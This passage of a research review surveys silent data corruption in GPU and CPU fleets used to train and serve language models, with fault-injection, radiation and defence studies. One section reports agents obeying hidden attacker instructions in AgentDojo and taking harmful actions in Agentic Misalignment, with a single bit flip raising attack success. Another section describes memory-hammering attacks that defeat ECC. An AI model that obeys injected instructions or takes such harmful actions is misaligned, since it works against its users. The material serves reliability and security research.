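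Unlike those two companies, Alibaba published exact numbers, covering more than a million processors in 28 data centres. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer over 32 months. They reported a processor as faulty only if the manufacturer confirmed the defect.

| Operator | How it found the defects | Defective per 10,000 |
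|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021 | Test library on hundreds of thousands of machines | Roughly 10 processors |
| Google, 2021 | Automatic detector, fleet size unpublished | Of the order of 10 machines |
| Alibaba, 2023 | 633 test programs on over a million processors | 3.61 processors |

The three companies used different tests, so Alibaba's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that its processors were better. A fleet's rate also depends on its mix of chips. Across the nine processor designs in Alibaba's fleet, the rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000, and newer designs were no more reliable than older ones.

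Alibaba caught 90% of its faulty processors before putting them into use. The rest, about one processor in 29,000, had passed every earlier test, and some had also passed several rounds of Alibaba's regular tests of machines in use. One faulty processor caused a service to report 26 false data errors in about four and a half hours.

Wang and colleagues examined 27 of the faulty processors in detail. About half had a single faulty core. In the others, every core was affected, though some failed far more often than others. When a floating-point calculation went wrong, the flipped bits were mostly in the mantissa, where flips change the value least. Four fifths of the errors in FP32 results changed the value by less than 5%. Errors in 32-bit integers were often larger, and 40% of them changed the value by more than 100%. About half of all the flips went from 0 to 1, so the faults as a whole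 didn't favour one direction.

### Why factory tests miss these defects

Factory tests are too short to expose many defects. According to Meta (2022), a manufacturer typically tests a server or processor for a few hours, and the company that assembles the system tests it for a couple of days at best. The rarest errors that Wang and colleagues measured appeared about once in 100 minutes, and only while the processor ran one particular test program. If a manufacturer divided four hours equally among 633 programs, each would run for about 23 seconds, and the one able to expose such a fault would have about a 0.4% chance of doing so.

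Some faulty processors produce errors only when they are hot, which makes them harder to find. One of Alibaba's processors idled at about 45°C and failed a certain test only above 59°C, still within its permitted range. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. On some processors, the number of errors per minute grew exponentially as the chip warmed up. A manufacturer could test every chip hot and for a long time, but this would be expensive and would wear out healthy chips.

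Heat explained some failures that were puzzling at first. One core failed only when other cores were busy, because they shared a cooling device with it, though not the defective part, and their work warmed the core. Another processor failed test Y only if test X had run first and heated the chip. Errors on a third became rarer after an update to the test software, because the new version was more efficient and made the processor produce less heat.

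In the Alibaba team's tests, errors became more frequent when the processor worked harder, even though the temperature was kept almost constant. Programs that exposed a defect used the faulty instruction far more often than programs that didn't expose it. On one processor, seven test programs used a defective instruction, but only two of them produced errors.

Whether a faulty core makes an error can also depend on the input data. A core may multiply nearly all pairs of 64-bit numbers correctly and get a few wrong. There are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible pairs, so a manufacturer can test only a tiny sample.

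Finally, some processors pass factory tests because their defects develop later. Meta reports that a device may start to fail its checks only after months of use.

### Llama 3 and Gemini

Training a large language model runs one calculation on thousands of processors for weeks, so faults that are rare on each device occur regularly. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta said that training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Planned work caused 47 of these interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of the other 419 to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' HBM3 memory, 54 to software bugs and six to silent data corruption.

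*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate from the same period by Google, which expected silent corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. That seems close to Meta's six events in 54 days, or one every nine days, but comparing the hardware would require knowing how many chips Google used.

The Llama 3 figures cover 16,000 GPUs running for 54 days, or about 20.7 million GPU-hours. They include six recognized cases of silent data corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, and because of chance alone the true figure could lie anywhere between one per 1.6 million and one per 9.4 million.

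In 2025, Meta reported about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of bit flips from radiation and similar causes. It attributed the higher rate to the denser circuits in AI accelerators. But the two rates are for different kinds of fault, and Meta had already found defects in roughly one in a thousand ordinary processors in 2021, so the new figure isn't evidence that accelerators are worse. Meta also gave no time period for the figure, so it can't be converted into events per GPU-hour.

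Since 2023, Meta has worked with Google, Microsoft, Arm, AMD, NVIDIA and Intel on common tests and metrics for silent data corruption. These companies and the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, also fund research on it. Common metrics would make operators' figures easier to compare, because one operator counts defective chips, another counts interrupted jobs, and a single defective chip can make hundreds of errors a minute.

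### Newer records from ByteDance

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Aegis during ByteDance's training jobs, which used around 10,000 GPUs each. Aegis looks for suspicious results and confirms them before reporting a fault, either by repeating the calculation or by comparing two runs of it that should match exactly. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs.

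That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, almost twice the Llama 3 rate. The difference could be due to chance or a better detector. At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a job on 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours. If all the GPU-hours had come from the same 10,000 GPUs, 13 faulty GPUs would be a rate of 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's figure.

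Most of the incidents did not trigger the usual alarms for infinite or undefined values, so an operator relying on those alarms would have recorded a much lower rate for the same hardware. After Aegis was in place, other checks found only one more case, which suggests that Aegis missed little of what ByteDance knew how to look for.

All the incidents came from permanent defects and recurred on the same GPUs. In training, a defective chip that keeps making errors is therefore probably a bigger concern than a stray particle that spoils one result. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also describe silent corruption from radiation as comparatively rare on the ground, though they expect it to matter more if companies put data centres in space.

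A second ByteDance group studied the defective chips themselves. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, analysed 23 GPUs with confirmed defects, and their diagnostic system had found 40 by the time they submitted the paper. They don't give the size of the cluster, so the 40 can't be turned into a rate. But they do show when the defects came to light:

| When ByteDance first detected the defect | Share of defective GPUs |
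|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of service | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around a year after deployment | 40% |

Alibaba, by contrast, caught nine tenths of its faulty processors before they entered service. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPUs wear out. The manufacturer's analysis supports this, suggesting that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance in the circuits. Error rates on defective GPUs also tended to climb over time.

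The dates alone can't prove this, because a factory defect could go unnoticed for a year until a calculation exposed it. Ma and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, since some of the faulty machines in their experiments were healthy at first and began failing the checks after use in training. Either way, a clean test at installation is weak evidence that a GPU will compute correctly for years.

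In one of the ByteDance cases, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two. It jumped again in runs five, six, eight and nine, at different points each time. A software bug would normally cause a jump at the same point in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

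In another case, a GPU miscounted how much data was going to each part of a mixture-of-experts model, and the program later crashed with an error about mismatched sizes. The error message pointed to a line of code with nothing wrong in it.

### Memory errors in GPU fleets

The ByteDance records concern errors in calculation. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source because ECC protected it and because the number of ECC errors on a GPU had no relation to silent corruption. The second reason is stronger. Three flips in one block can get past ECC, but memory bad enough to produce triple flips should also produce many single and double ones, which would raise the count.

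For memory itself, operators mostly have records of errors that the hardware detected. Converting the Llama 3 counts to the same unit as before shows how much more common those are:

| Record | Events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: interruptions from HBM3 memory | 72 | 290,000 |
| Llama 3: interruptions from on-chip memory | 19 | 1.1 million |
| Llama 3: interruptions from silent corruption | 6 | 3.5 million |
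| ByteDance: confirmed silent corruption | 18 | 1.9 million |

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs of three models in the research supercomputer Delta. For the H100s, in service only since August 2024, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists ten double-bit errors, nine uncorrectable memory errors that the GPU contained, and five failed attempts to replace a damaged row of memory with a spare. Failed replacements usually mean that the spare rows have run out, which is odd in new hardware, and the researchers thought the H100's memory might have a problem that needed watching.

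Delta's H100s had 112 errors of all kinds, with an average of 4,114 hours between them. That implies about 460,000 hours of operation and one double-bit error per 46,000 hours. If the researchers counted hours per server, with several GPUs in each, the rate per GPU is proportionally lower. The average is a poor guide to memory errors because 70 of the 112 errors had a code that NVIDIA's manual doesn't explain. The H100s went much longer between errors than the older GPUs, probably because people used them less.

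These counts measure how often memory errors stop a job, but none of these records measures how often a weight changes in GPU memory and stays changed. A rough guess could start from the detected errors and assume that flips which escape ECC are much rarer than flips which trigger it. How much rarer depends on how often several bits fail together, which varies with the type of memory and the cause of the fault.

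### Inference fleets

Records from machines that serve finished models are even sparser. Meta says that silent corruption in these machines can affect thousands of users and reach the output of language models, but gives no count of such events. It also warns that wrong results can bypass rules on privacy or data integrity, because the corruption isn't confined to one part of the system. The summary of NVIDIA's talk *Silent Errors in Large-Scale LLM Training* describes the effect on both training and inference as poorly understood.

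A thousand replicas of a 70-billion-weight model, each on two GPUs, would use 2,000 GPUs. As a crude estimate from ByteDance's training figures, such a fleet would have one incident about every 40 days. But inference runs different calculations than training, at different temperatures and loads, and these conditions determine whether a defect shows up, so the real interval could be much shorter or longer.

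An incident spreads less far in inference than in training. The error stays with the replica that the faulty GPU serves, but every user of that replica is exposed until somebody removes the GPU from service, which can take a while. One of Meta's screening programs needs 45 to 60 days to cover the entire fleet, although a faster one does so in days.

A defective GPU may also be harder to spot during inference than during training. Engineers watch the loss throughout training and can often repeat a suspicious step, but they have no correct value to compare with a language model's answer to a new question. Meta finds large deviations fairly easily with automatic detectors, but small ones can take extensive debugging to find.

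### Corruption that nobody noticed

The rates of silent corruption given here include only cases that somebody noticed, investigated and attributed to hardware, so they can miss cases at any of those steps.

Wang and colleagues knew of faulty processors that their 633 test programs couldn't catch, because the errors appeared only when several threads competed in complicated ways. A newer method from Stanford and Google, *ITHICA* (2026), checks individual instructions while a program runs. Vavelidou, Banerjee and colleagues tried it on more than 3,000 servers. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026), it found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs. If Alibaba's tests missed a similar share, its rate of faulty processors would rise from 3.6 to about 5 per 10,000.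 This estimate is only illustrative, because the two teams used different tests and machines, and even the new method can't show how many defects it missed.

Tests can also miss defects by chance. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. An operator who ran the job only once or twice would almost certainly have declared the GPU healthy.

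Other errors are too small to attract attention. On one of ByteDance's defective GPUs, wrong results were off by less than 0.001, which later steps in the calculation can absorb. Most training teams monitor the loss and the gradients, but this would have revealed only a quarter of the defective GPUs that ByteDance eventually confirmed.

Even when the symptoms are obvious, engineers tend to look for a software bug first. At ByteDance, they often spent days or weeks investigating the software before suspecting a GPU. A less patient team might restart the job, see it succeed and stop investigating. Some of the 54 interruptions that Meta attributed to software bugs during Llama 3 training could have been caused by hardware faults, though there is no evidence that any were.

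Wang and colleagues accept that their count may also include false positives, but there are unlikely to be many because the manufacturer confirmed each faulty processor. Missed cases are probably the larger source of error in all these records.

Trends over time are even harder to interpret than the rates. Better tests find more defects in the same hardware, so a rising count may reflect improved testing or more defective chips. Google couldn't tell which explained its own figures. A falling count could likewise mean fewer defective chips or less thorough testing.

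Estimates of how much the tests miss have the same weakness, because they leave out defective GPUs that no method has ever caught. Zheng and colleagues report that standard hardware tools caught 30% of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs and that their own system caught all of them. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, say that offline diagnostic tools catch about 70% of the company's confirmed defective GPUs. The two groups may have used different tools or different sets of GPUs.

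## Experiments with faulty machines and injected random faults

Fleet records show that defective chips are used to train and run models, but rarely show how the defects affected those models. Researchers have studied these effects by training models on machines known to be faulty, deliberately altering values in working machines, and exposing running processors to a particle beam. Only the first method uses the defects found in data centres.

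### Fifteen machines that failed their tests

Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced wrong results without reporting an error. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at the same time. To rule out ordinary rounding differences, they used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. They confirmed that the healthy machines then agreed exactly, so they could attribute any difference within a pair to corruption.

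Errors build up during training, so the team measured them at three levels:

- **One submodule.** Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. After each part, the team compared the two machines' results and overwrote the faulty machine's with the correct ones, so no error could carry over into the next measurement.
- **One training step.** Errors could build up within a step. The team then compared the gradients and copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one before the next step.
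- **A training period.** The team corrected nothing and let the two models drift apart.

The machines varied enormously. Here are six of them:

| Machine | Wrong values in the forward attention calculation | Worst gradient error, as a share of the gradient's size |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |
| 13 | none | 0.4% |
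| 2 | none | 0.2% |

Three of the 15 machines made no errors in the submodule test, but all 15 made errors in the one-step test. Machine 14 rarely erred in the submodule test but got the gradient wrong at every step in the one-step test. The constant comparing and overwriting in the submodule test slowed the machines down, and a less busy chip makes fewer errors. The errors came in bursts, with long stretches of correct results in between.

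In one backward calculation on machine 9, the wrong values were off by an average of nearly 10 trillion times the correct value. The correct values there were probably almost zero, because the same machine's gradient was never off by more than 1.7%. No machine's gradient error exceeded 5.1%, and the median machine's largest error was 0.8%. Training normally tolerates more noise than that, since every batch of text gives a somewhat different gradient.

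When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch without corrections, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights steadily diverged. Machine 13's weights matched its partner's exactly for 450 steps, then diverged quickly after an error. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some machines made far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that an error mainly triggers the divergence by putting the model on a different path, and that ordinary training then widens the gap.

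They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tasks. Most results were as good as on healthy hardware, but on a reading task called CosmosQA, the loss spiked on several machines. The model recovered when the spike came in the middle of training. On machine 6 the spike came near the end, and the finished model scored 0%, a failure any test would have caught. The model trained on the healthy machine scored 91%.

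In these experiments, one faulty machine trained a model by itself. In a large training run, it would be one of many machines, and its errors would usually affect the model less.

### Why the same loss can hide a different model

The only way to know whether two models behave alike is to compare their answers. The loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss even if one is slightly better at arithmetic and the other at history. The distance between their weights isn't a reliable measure either, because swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes many weights but none of the model's outputs.

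Ma and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' answers. On a maths test, the model from machine 5 scored 37.19% and the one from a healthy machine scored 37.22%, yet they answered 35% of the questions differently. On CosmosQA, where accuracy was about 90%, the models that differed from the healthy machine's model typically disagreed with it on about 5% of questions.

When the team trained on a healthy machine but shuffled the data differently, the disagreement was 57% on the maths test and 7% on CosmosQA. The usual effect of the faulty hardware was therefore no larger than that of a reshuffle, which nobody regards as damage. However, test results from a healthy run don't automatically apply to a second run of the same recipe on faulty hardware, so the developer has to test the model from that second run.

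### Which errors harm training

Fault injection lets researchers choose where an error occurs, which they can't do with a real defect. Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models on a single GPU and flipped one bit in an input to a matrix multiplication just before the GPU ran it. They restored the bit right after the multiplication, so only its result was wrong. In an initial test of every bit position in BF16, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss.

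The effect of an error also depended on whether it occurred in a training step's forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, or its backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Errors in the forward pass caused at most brief spikes in the loss, but those in the backward pass directly affected the weight updates. The size of the gradient, normally about 2, sometimes jumped as high as 10<sup>19</sup>.

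Most training software limits such jumps by clipping. If the gradient *g* has a size ‖*g*‖ above a limit *τ*, the software replaces it with

(*τ* / ‖*g*‖) × *g*

which has size *τ*. This prevented most of the serious damage, but it has an odd side effect. If one error makes the size infinite, the factor becomes zero and the software throws away the whole gradient. The weights then move only by momentum, meaning in the direction of earlier steps. In a run that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could waste a step for all of them, though the team didn't test this.

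The effect depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one of every ten steps, and 4.33 with a fault in one of every 100. With a fault in one of every 1,000 steps, the loss was again 4.30, so training had recovered from the errors.

In longer runs, the team injected faults into the two most sensitive backward operations about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. Each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. When the software detected suspicious updates and repeated those steps, the loss returned to its fault-free level.

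In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of the transformer more closely. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models, and recorded the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end. The parts ranked differently on the two measures.

Lasting harm came mainly from errors in queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares to decide which earlier words matter for the current one. Attention turns the comparison into shares that add up to 1, so a corrupted query produces an output of normal size that draws on the wrong words. The loss barely changes at the time, but the model keeps learning from the mistake. Errors in the feed-forward part and in the values, which carry the content that attention passes on, instead caused a large spike that later normalization and clean updates gradually removed.

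In the backward pass, the location hardly mattered, but the size of the gradients did. Small numbers have more 0s in the exponent field, and a flip that turns one of them into a 1 makes the number larger. A BF16 gradient of about 2<sup>−15</sup> has the exponent field 01110000, so flipping any of five of its eight exponent bits enlarges it. The team multiplied all gradients by 2<sup>15</sup> during the backward pass, which changes this field to 01111111, and divided them by the same factor afterwards. With the scaled gradient, flipping any of the last seven exponent bits shrinks it, and flipping the top bit gives infinity or NaN, which software can easily detect.

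Xia and colleagues combined this scaling with two checks on the forward pass. They calculated the queries and keys twice and watched for abnormal jumps in size elsewhere. They then trained two larger models for about 800 steps, with faults at nearly every step.

| Model | Values corrupted each time | Rise in perplexity, unprotected | Rise in perplexity, protected | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
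| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 4.04 | none | 1.65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100,000 | training failed | 0.17 | 1.65% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10 | 5.43 | none | 6.76% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100,000 | training failed | 0.18 | 6.76% |

For the smaller faults, scaling alone prevented most of the rise in perplexity, limiting it to 0.07 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. Even with full protection and no rise in perplexity, Llama's most probable next token differed from the fault-free model's at about 1% of positions.

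Both teams switched the faults off when they repeated a step. Their results may therefore overstate how well repetition works in practice, because a GPU with a permanent defect could make the same error again.

### Error patterns from a simulated H100

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, tried to make injected faults more realistic. The team, which included NVIDIA engineers, simulated the H100 GPU's circuit design and fixed single points in it at 0 or 1. They recorded more than 6,000 error patterns and kept those that the chip's own protection would miss. Then they replayed these patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2, a small, old language model.

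The results for the smaller version, with 124 million weights, depended on the number format. "Unchanged" means the final perplexity was within 1% of normal.

| Format | Unchanged | Finished, but changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8, an 8-bit format, the most resilient because almost all the runs that survived in it were normal. But FP8 also had the smallest share of runs that finished unharmed. Which measure matters depends on what the developer is worried about. A crash wastes time, but nobody releases a crashed model, so the middle column matters most for safety.

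Faults in up to 1% of training steps left perplexity unchanged, but faults in 5% or more of steps did harm. Faults that began early in training did more damage than those that began later. When a fault occurred in every step, the median FP16 run still ended at a perplexity of 28.58, compared with a normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

In some runs of the slightly larger GPT-2, the loss stayed normal throughout while the weights drifted. These models still scored lower than fault-free ones on two tests of reading and common sense. If confirmed, this would be more worrying than Ma and colleagues' result. But confirming it requires a comparison with several fault-free runs, because reshuffling the data alone moved accuracy by up to 2.5 points in their experiments.

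The injection studies seem to disagree about the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs dilutes them. Averaging helps only with moderate errors, since an error of 10<sup>19</sup> is still far too large after it is divided by 16. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so their errors weren't diluted. Both teams found that errors in gradients passed back from layer to layer can do serious damage.

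### Faults while a model is answering

*Not All Errors Are Equal* compared wrong calculations with flipped weights by injecting one random flip at a time into three models with 4 to 9 billion weights. Averaged over the models, no test score fell by more than about five points. Accuracy on a programming test was 42.4% without faults, 40.2% after a wrong calculation while the model was reading the prompt, and 38.2% after a flip in a weight, which affected every later word.

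The effect of an error depended on when it occurred and in which layer. In multiple-choice tests the first token is usually the answer, so errors after it had almost no effect. Errors in early and middle layers mostly faded as later layers processed the result, but errors in the last three or four layers had little chance to fade. Mixture-of-experts models were less affected by bit flips in weights, because the flipped bit is often in an expert that the model isn't using.

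Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the weights at rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 and gave the models hard maths and programming problems to see how their answers went wrong. At low rates, most of the bad answers were fluent but illogical. At high rates, they were strings of nonsense. On the programming problems, the shift to nonsense came abruptly above one flip per billion bits. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate means about 110 flips, of which about seven would hit a top exponent bit, so a collapse near that rate is plausible.

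The finding about low rates is less convincing, because at one flip per trillion bits the same model would have no flipped bits in about nine runs out of ten. Many of its illogical answers may be mistakes it would also make on hardware without faults.

GPUs also calculate things other than the model's numbers, such as memory addresses. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors (2026)* injected faults into individual GPU instructions and found that flips in low-order bits rarely affected accuracy. But flips in the lowest bit caused a detected error 26% of the time, possibly because an address off by one byte is often invalid.

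An agent, a model that acts through tools in repeated steps, sometimes has the chance to correct itself. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues flipped two random bits in one random weight and left them flipped for the whole task. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task after 3% to 26% of malformed tool calls. They never recovered when the model got stuck repeating a single token, which happened in 1% to 11% of runs with faults.

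### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Rubey and colleagues also measured safety-related behaviour after random faults, using AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment. AgentDojo gives an agent text containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys them. Agentic Misalignment puts the agent in fictional situations where it can choose to do something harmful.

| Test | Model | Without faults | With random faults |
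|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attack succeeds | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| | Granite 4.1 30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| | Granite 4.1 30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

On average, random faults barely changed AgentDojo results. The rate of harmful actions rose by nine percentage points for Qwen3.6 and fell slightly for the other two models. The fault-free rates are all multiples of 1/18, so they may rest on only 18 distinct cases. If so, the rise for Qwen3.6 could easily be due to chance.

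A single fault can have a much larger effect than the average. The team took one random fault that had led to a successful attack and reran all the AgentDojo tasks with it. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and in the tasks involving the messaging program Slack it rose from 57% to 92%. The agent's success at its proper tasks went from 56% to 58%, so an operator who monitored only that would have seen nothing wrong. The fault isn't typical, because the team picked it for having already caused trouble, and the paper doesn't estimate how many random faults are like it. But the result shows that a flip that weakens a model's defences while leaving its abilities intact can occur by accident, without anyone searching for it.

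Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) extended their earlier work on the shared key-value cache in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, which tested whether changed answers were also worse. They chose which bit of a number to flip, as an attacker might, but picked the number at random. The cached instructions told Qwen3-8B not to give medical advice, and the test used 89 borderline medical requests that the model had correctly refused before. They flipped the top mantissa bit in 30 different places. In 11 of the 30 cases, the model answered at least one request by refusing as instructed and then making a medical claim anyway, for example that a stiff neck came from the pillow.

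Twelve of the 2,670 answers were bad, and all 12 came from the same two requests. In the tests of factual and multiple-choice questions, the harm was also mostly limited to questions that the model sometimes got wrong without any fault. A bit flip seems to change the model's answer in borderline cases rather than disable a rule the model follows.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* included TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions. The test measures knowledge as much as honesty. The average score fell from 62.8% to 60.4% in the worst condition, which was no larger than the drop on other tests.

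None of these studies tested whether a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with weapons, still refuses them after a random fault, or whether a fault makes a model more likely to deceive its users. The training studies didn't measure any safety behaviour, so they don't show whether a faulty GPU during safety training would make that training less effective.

### Radiation tests

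A particle beam produces real random faults far faster than they occur naturally. Google is considering data centres in orbit, where there is much more radiation, so it tested its own AI chip, the TPU. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design (2025)* describes how the team aimed a 67 MeV proton beam at a TPU system running at full power, covering both the processor and its HBM memory.

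Memory errors that ECC couldn't repair halted the tests, and the system crashed about once for every 5,000 rad of radiation per chip. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute (2026)*, a well-shielded satellite in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rad a year. Google judged the resulting five-year dose of 750 rad acceptable for the chip.

If crashes in orbit follow the same ratio, each chip would crash about once in 33 years, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a crash about every 29 hours. Operators notice these crashes, but the crash rate alone doesn't measure how often radiation would silently change a model's answers.

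*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator (2026)* did find silent errors in a much smaller system, a programmable chip running the image classifier ResNet-20. In a proton beam, the system sometimes lost service and sometimes gave wrong outputs without warning. All nine fault onsets counted in the paper occurred under a wide beam that also hit the board's memory and other circuits, and none under a narrower beam that hit mainly the processor. This suggests that the surrounding parts were more vulnerable than the processor, but nine events are too few to be sure.

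### How injected faults differ from real ones

Injected faults resemble real ones in the main respects: most errors have little effect, a few ruin a model, and weights can drift while the loss looks normal. In other respects, injected faults imitate real ones only roughly.

Most injection studies flip bits independently and uniformly at random, but real defects cause errors in patterns. In Tyagi and colleagues' circuit simulations, one defect corrupted small square patches of a matrix, always in the same bit, while another corrupted entire rows. On Alibaba's faulty processors, most floating-point errors were in the mantissa, where flips do the least harm. Uniform flips hit the exponent more often than those faults did, so they probably exaggerate the damage from a typical defect.

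Injected faults also differ from real ones in timing. Even Tyagi and colleagues chose at random whether their simulated defect took effect in a given step. Real errors depend on heat, load and the data, which is why they came in bursts on Ma and colleagues' machines.

The most awkward difference between injected and real faults may be where they occur. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplications, which take up much of a GPU's time. But they suspect that most of the real faults on Ma and colleagues' machines occurred elsewhere, because a check designed for matrix multiplication missed most of them.

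Rubey and colleagues used two-bit flips because ordinary ECC repairs single flips, but SECDED normally detects two flips in a block as well. Their experiments therefore represent a GPU with ECC switched off better than a well-protected server.

The injection rates are also far above those recorded in fleets, as Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge. Faults at nearly every step are unrealistic for a whole fleet but may be realistic for a single defective GPU, since machine 14 made errors at every step of one experiment.

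Experiments on real hardware have a selection bias. Ma and colleagues could study only machines that had failed the provider's tests, and they had just 15. A machine with a defect that the tests missed would have stayed in service, and the effects of that defect could be milder or just harder to notice.

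## How well error correction, checksums and repeated computation catch faults

Operators can look for faults in memory, in calculations or in a model's answers. Engineers designed most of these checks to catch accidental faults rather than attacks, and many can't detect a weight that changes after the server loads the model file.

| Defence | What it checks | Does it catch a weight that changes after loading? |
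|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Each block of data, at every read | Usually, but three flips in one block can get through |
| Row activation counting | How often each memory row opens | No, but it can prevent Rowhammer flips |
| Repeated hashing | All the weights, at intervals | Yes, at the next check |
| Matrix checksums | Each multiplication | Only with a reference value from the tested file |
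| Limits on values | The size of weights or results | Only if the change is large |
| Fleet screening | Machines between jobs | No |
| Duplicated computation | The results of two machines | Only if the second machine loaded its own copy |
| Attestation | Software at launch | No |
| Output comparison | A sample of answers | Only if the change affects the sampled answers |

### Error-correcting memory

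In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues also found that ECC on the RTX A6000 slowed machine-learning benchmarks by 3–10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and took up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. Systems with such cards leave ECC off by default.

This is a small overhead for a check that covers every read and repairs single flips immediately. But a deliberate attack can defeat ECC, as GPUThor did on a workstation card. The card counts the errors it corrects, which can alert an operator to memory hammering. However, Lin and colleagues note that a user without special privileges can also read the count, so an attacker could use it to check whether the hammering is working.

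### Counting how often rows open

The DDR5 standard includes an optional defence called per-row activation counting. Each memory row has its own counter, which goes up by one whenever the row opens. When a counter reaches a limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses normal traffic while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), each pause lasts 350 nanoseconds and an alert can trigger up to four of them.

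The same paper reports that secure versions of this design work even for memory in which fewer than 100 openings can flip a bit. The A6000's memory needed about 12,000 openings to flip a bit, so the margin would be large. But updating the counters makes every row opening slower, even when nobody is attacking. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 8.4%, and *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports up to 10% for two earlier designs. Keeping the counters in a separate part of the chip reduces the delay but can raise energy use by more than 10%.

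*From Fleet to Lab* proposes putting defences in the memory controller. Its designs add no overhead in normal use, and one slows the system by 4.3% during an attack. They could also protect DDR5 modules already in use.

When Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer in 2025, they knew of no commercial system that used activation counting. The standard for it covers DDR5, not the GDDR6 memory they attacked. Counting activations also doesn't prevent faults caused by radiation or worn-out chips, and a plain count doesn't record how long a row stays open, which is what matters in RowPress.

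### Hashing the weights again

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, describes a way to check a model file for changes. The developer signs a list of hashes covering every part of the model, and the server recomputes the hashes before it loads anything. This check rejected a model with six altered weight arrays. Like any check of the file, it can't detect changes made afterward.

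The obvious remedy is to hash the weights in GPU memory repeatedly. *SilentStriker* dismisses scanning billions of weights because of prohibitive overhead but doesn't measure that overhead. A rough calculation suggests that it is small. Generating a token typically requires reading all of a language model's weights from memory, so reading them once more for a hash uses about as much memory traffic as generating one extra token. If a replica reads its weights 30 times per second and hashes them once a minute, hashing adds one read to every 1,800. Even if the hash took 20 times as long as an ordinary read, it would add only about 1% to the running time.

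Weights don't change during inference unless a fault corrupts them, so rounding can't cause a false alarm. The main drawback is delay, since a harmful flip could affect up to a minute of answers before the next check.

Yamamoto and Matsuura tested software that hashes each block of the shared key-value cache when the block is complete and again whenever a new request reuses it. The software caught all 120 flips they injected and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. A flip is practically certain to change the hash, so the 120 detections mainly show that the software works.

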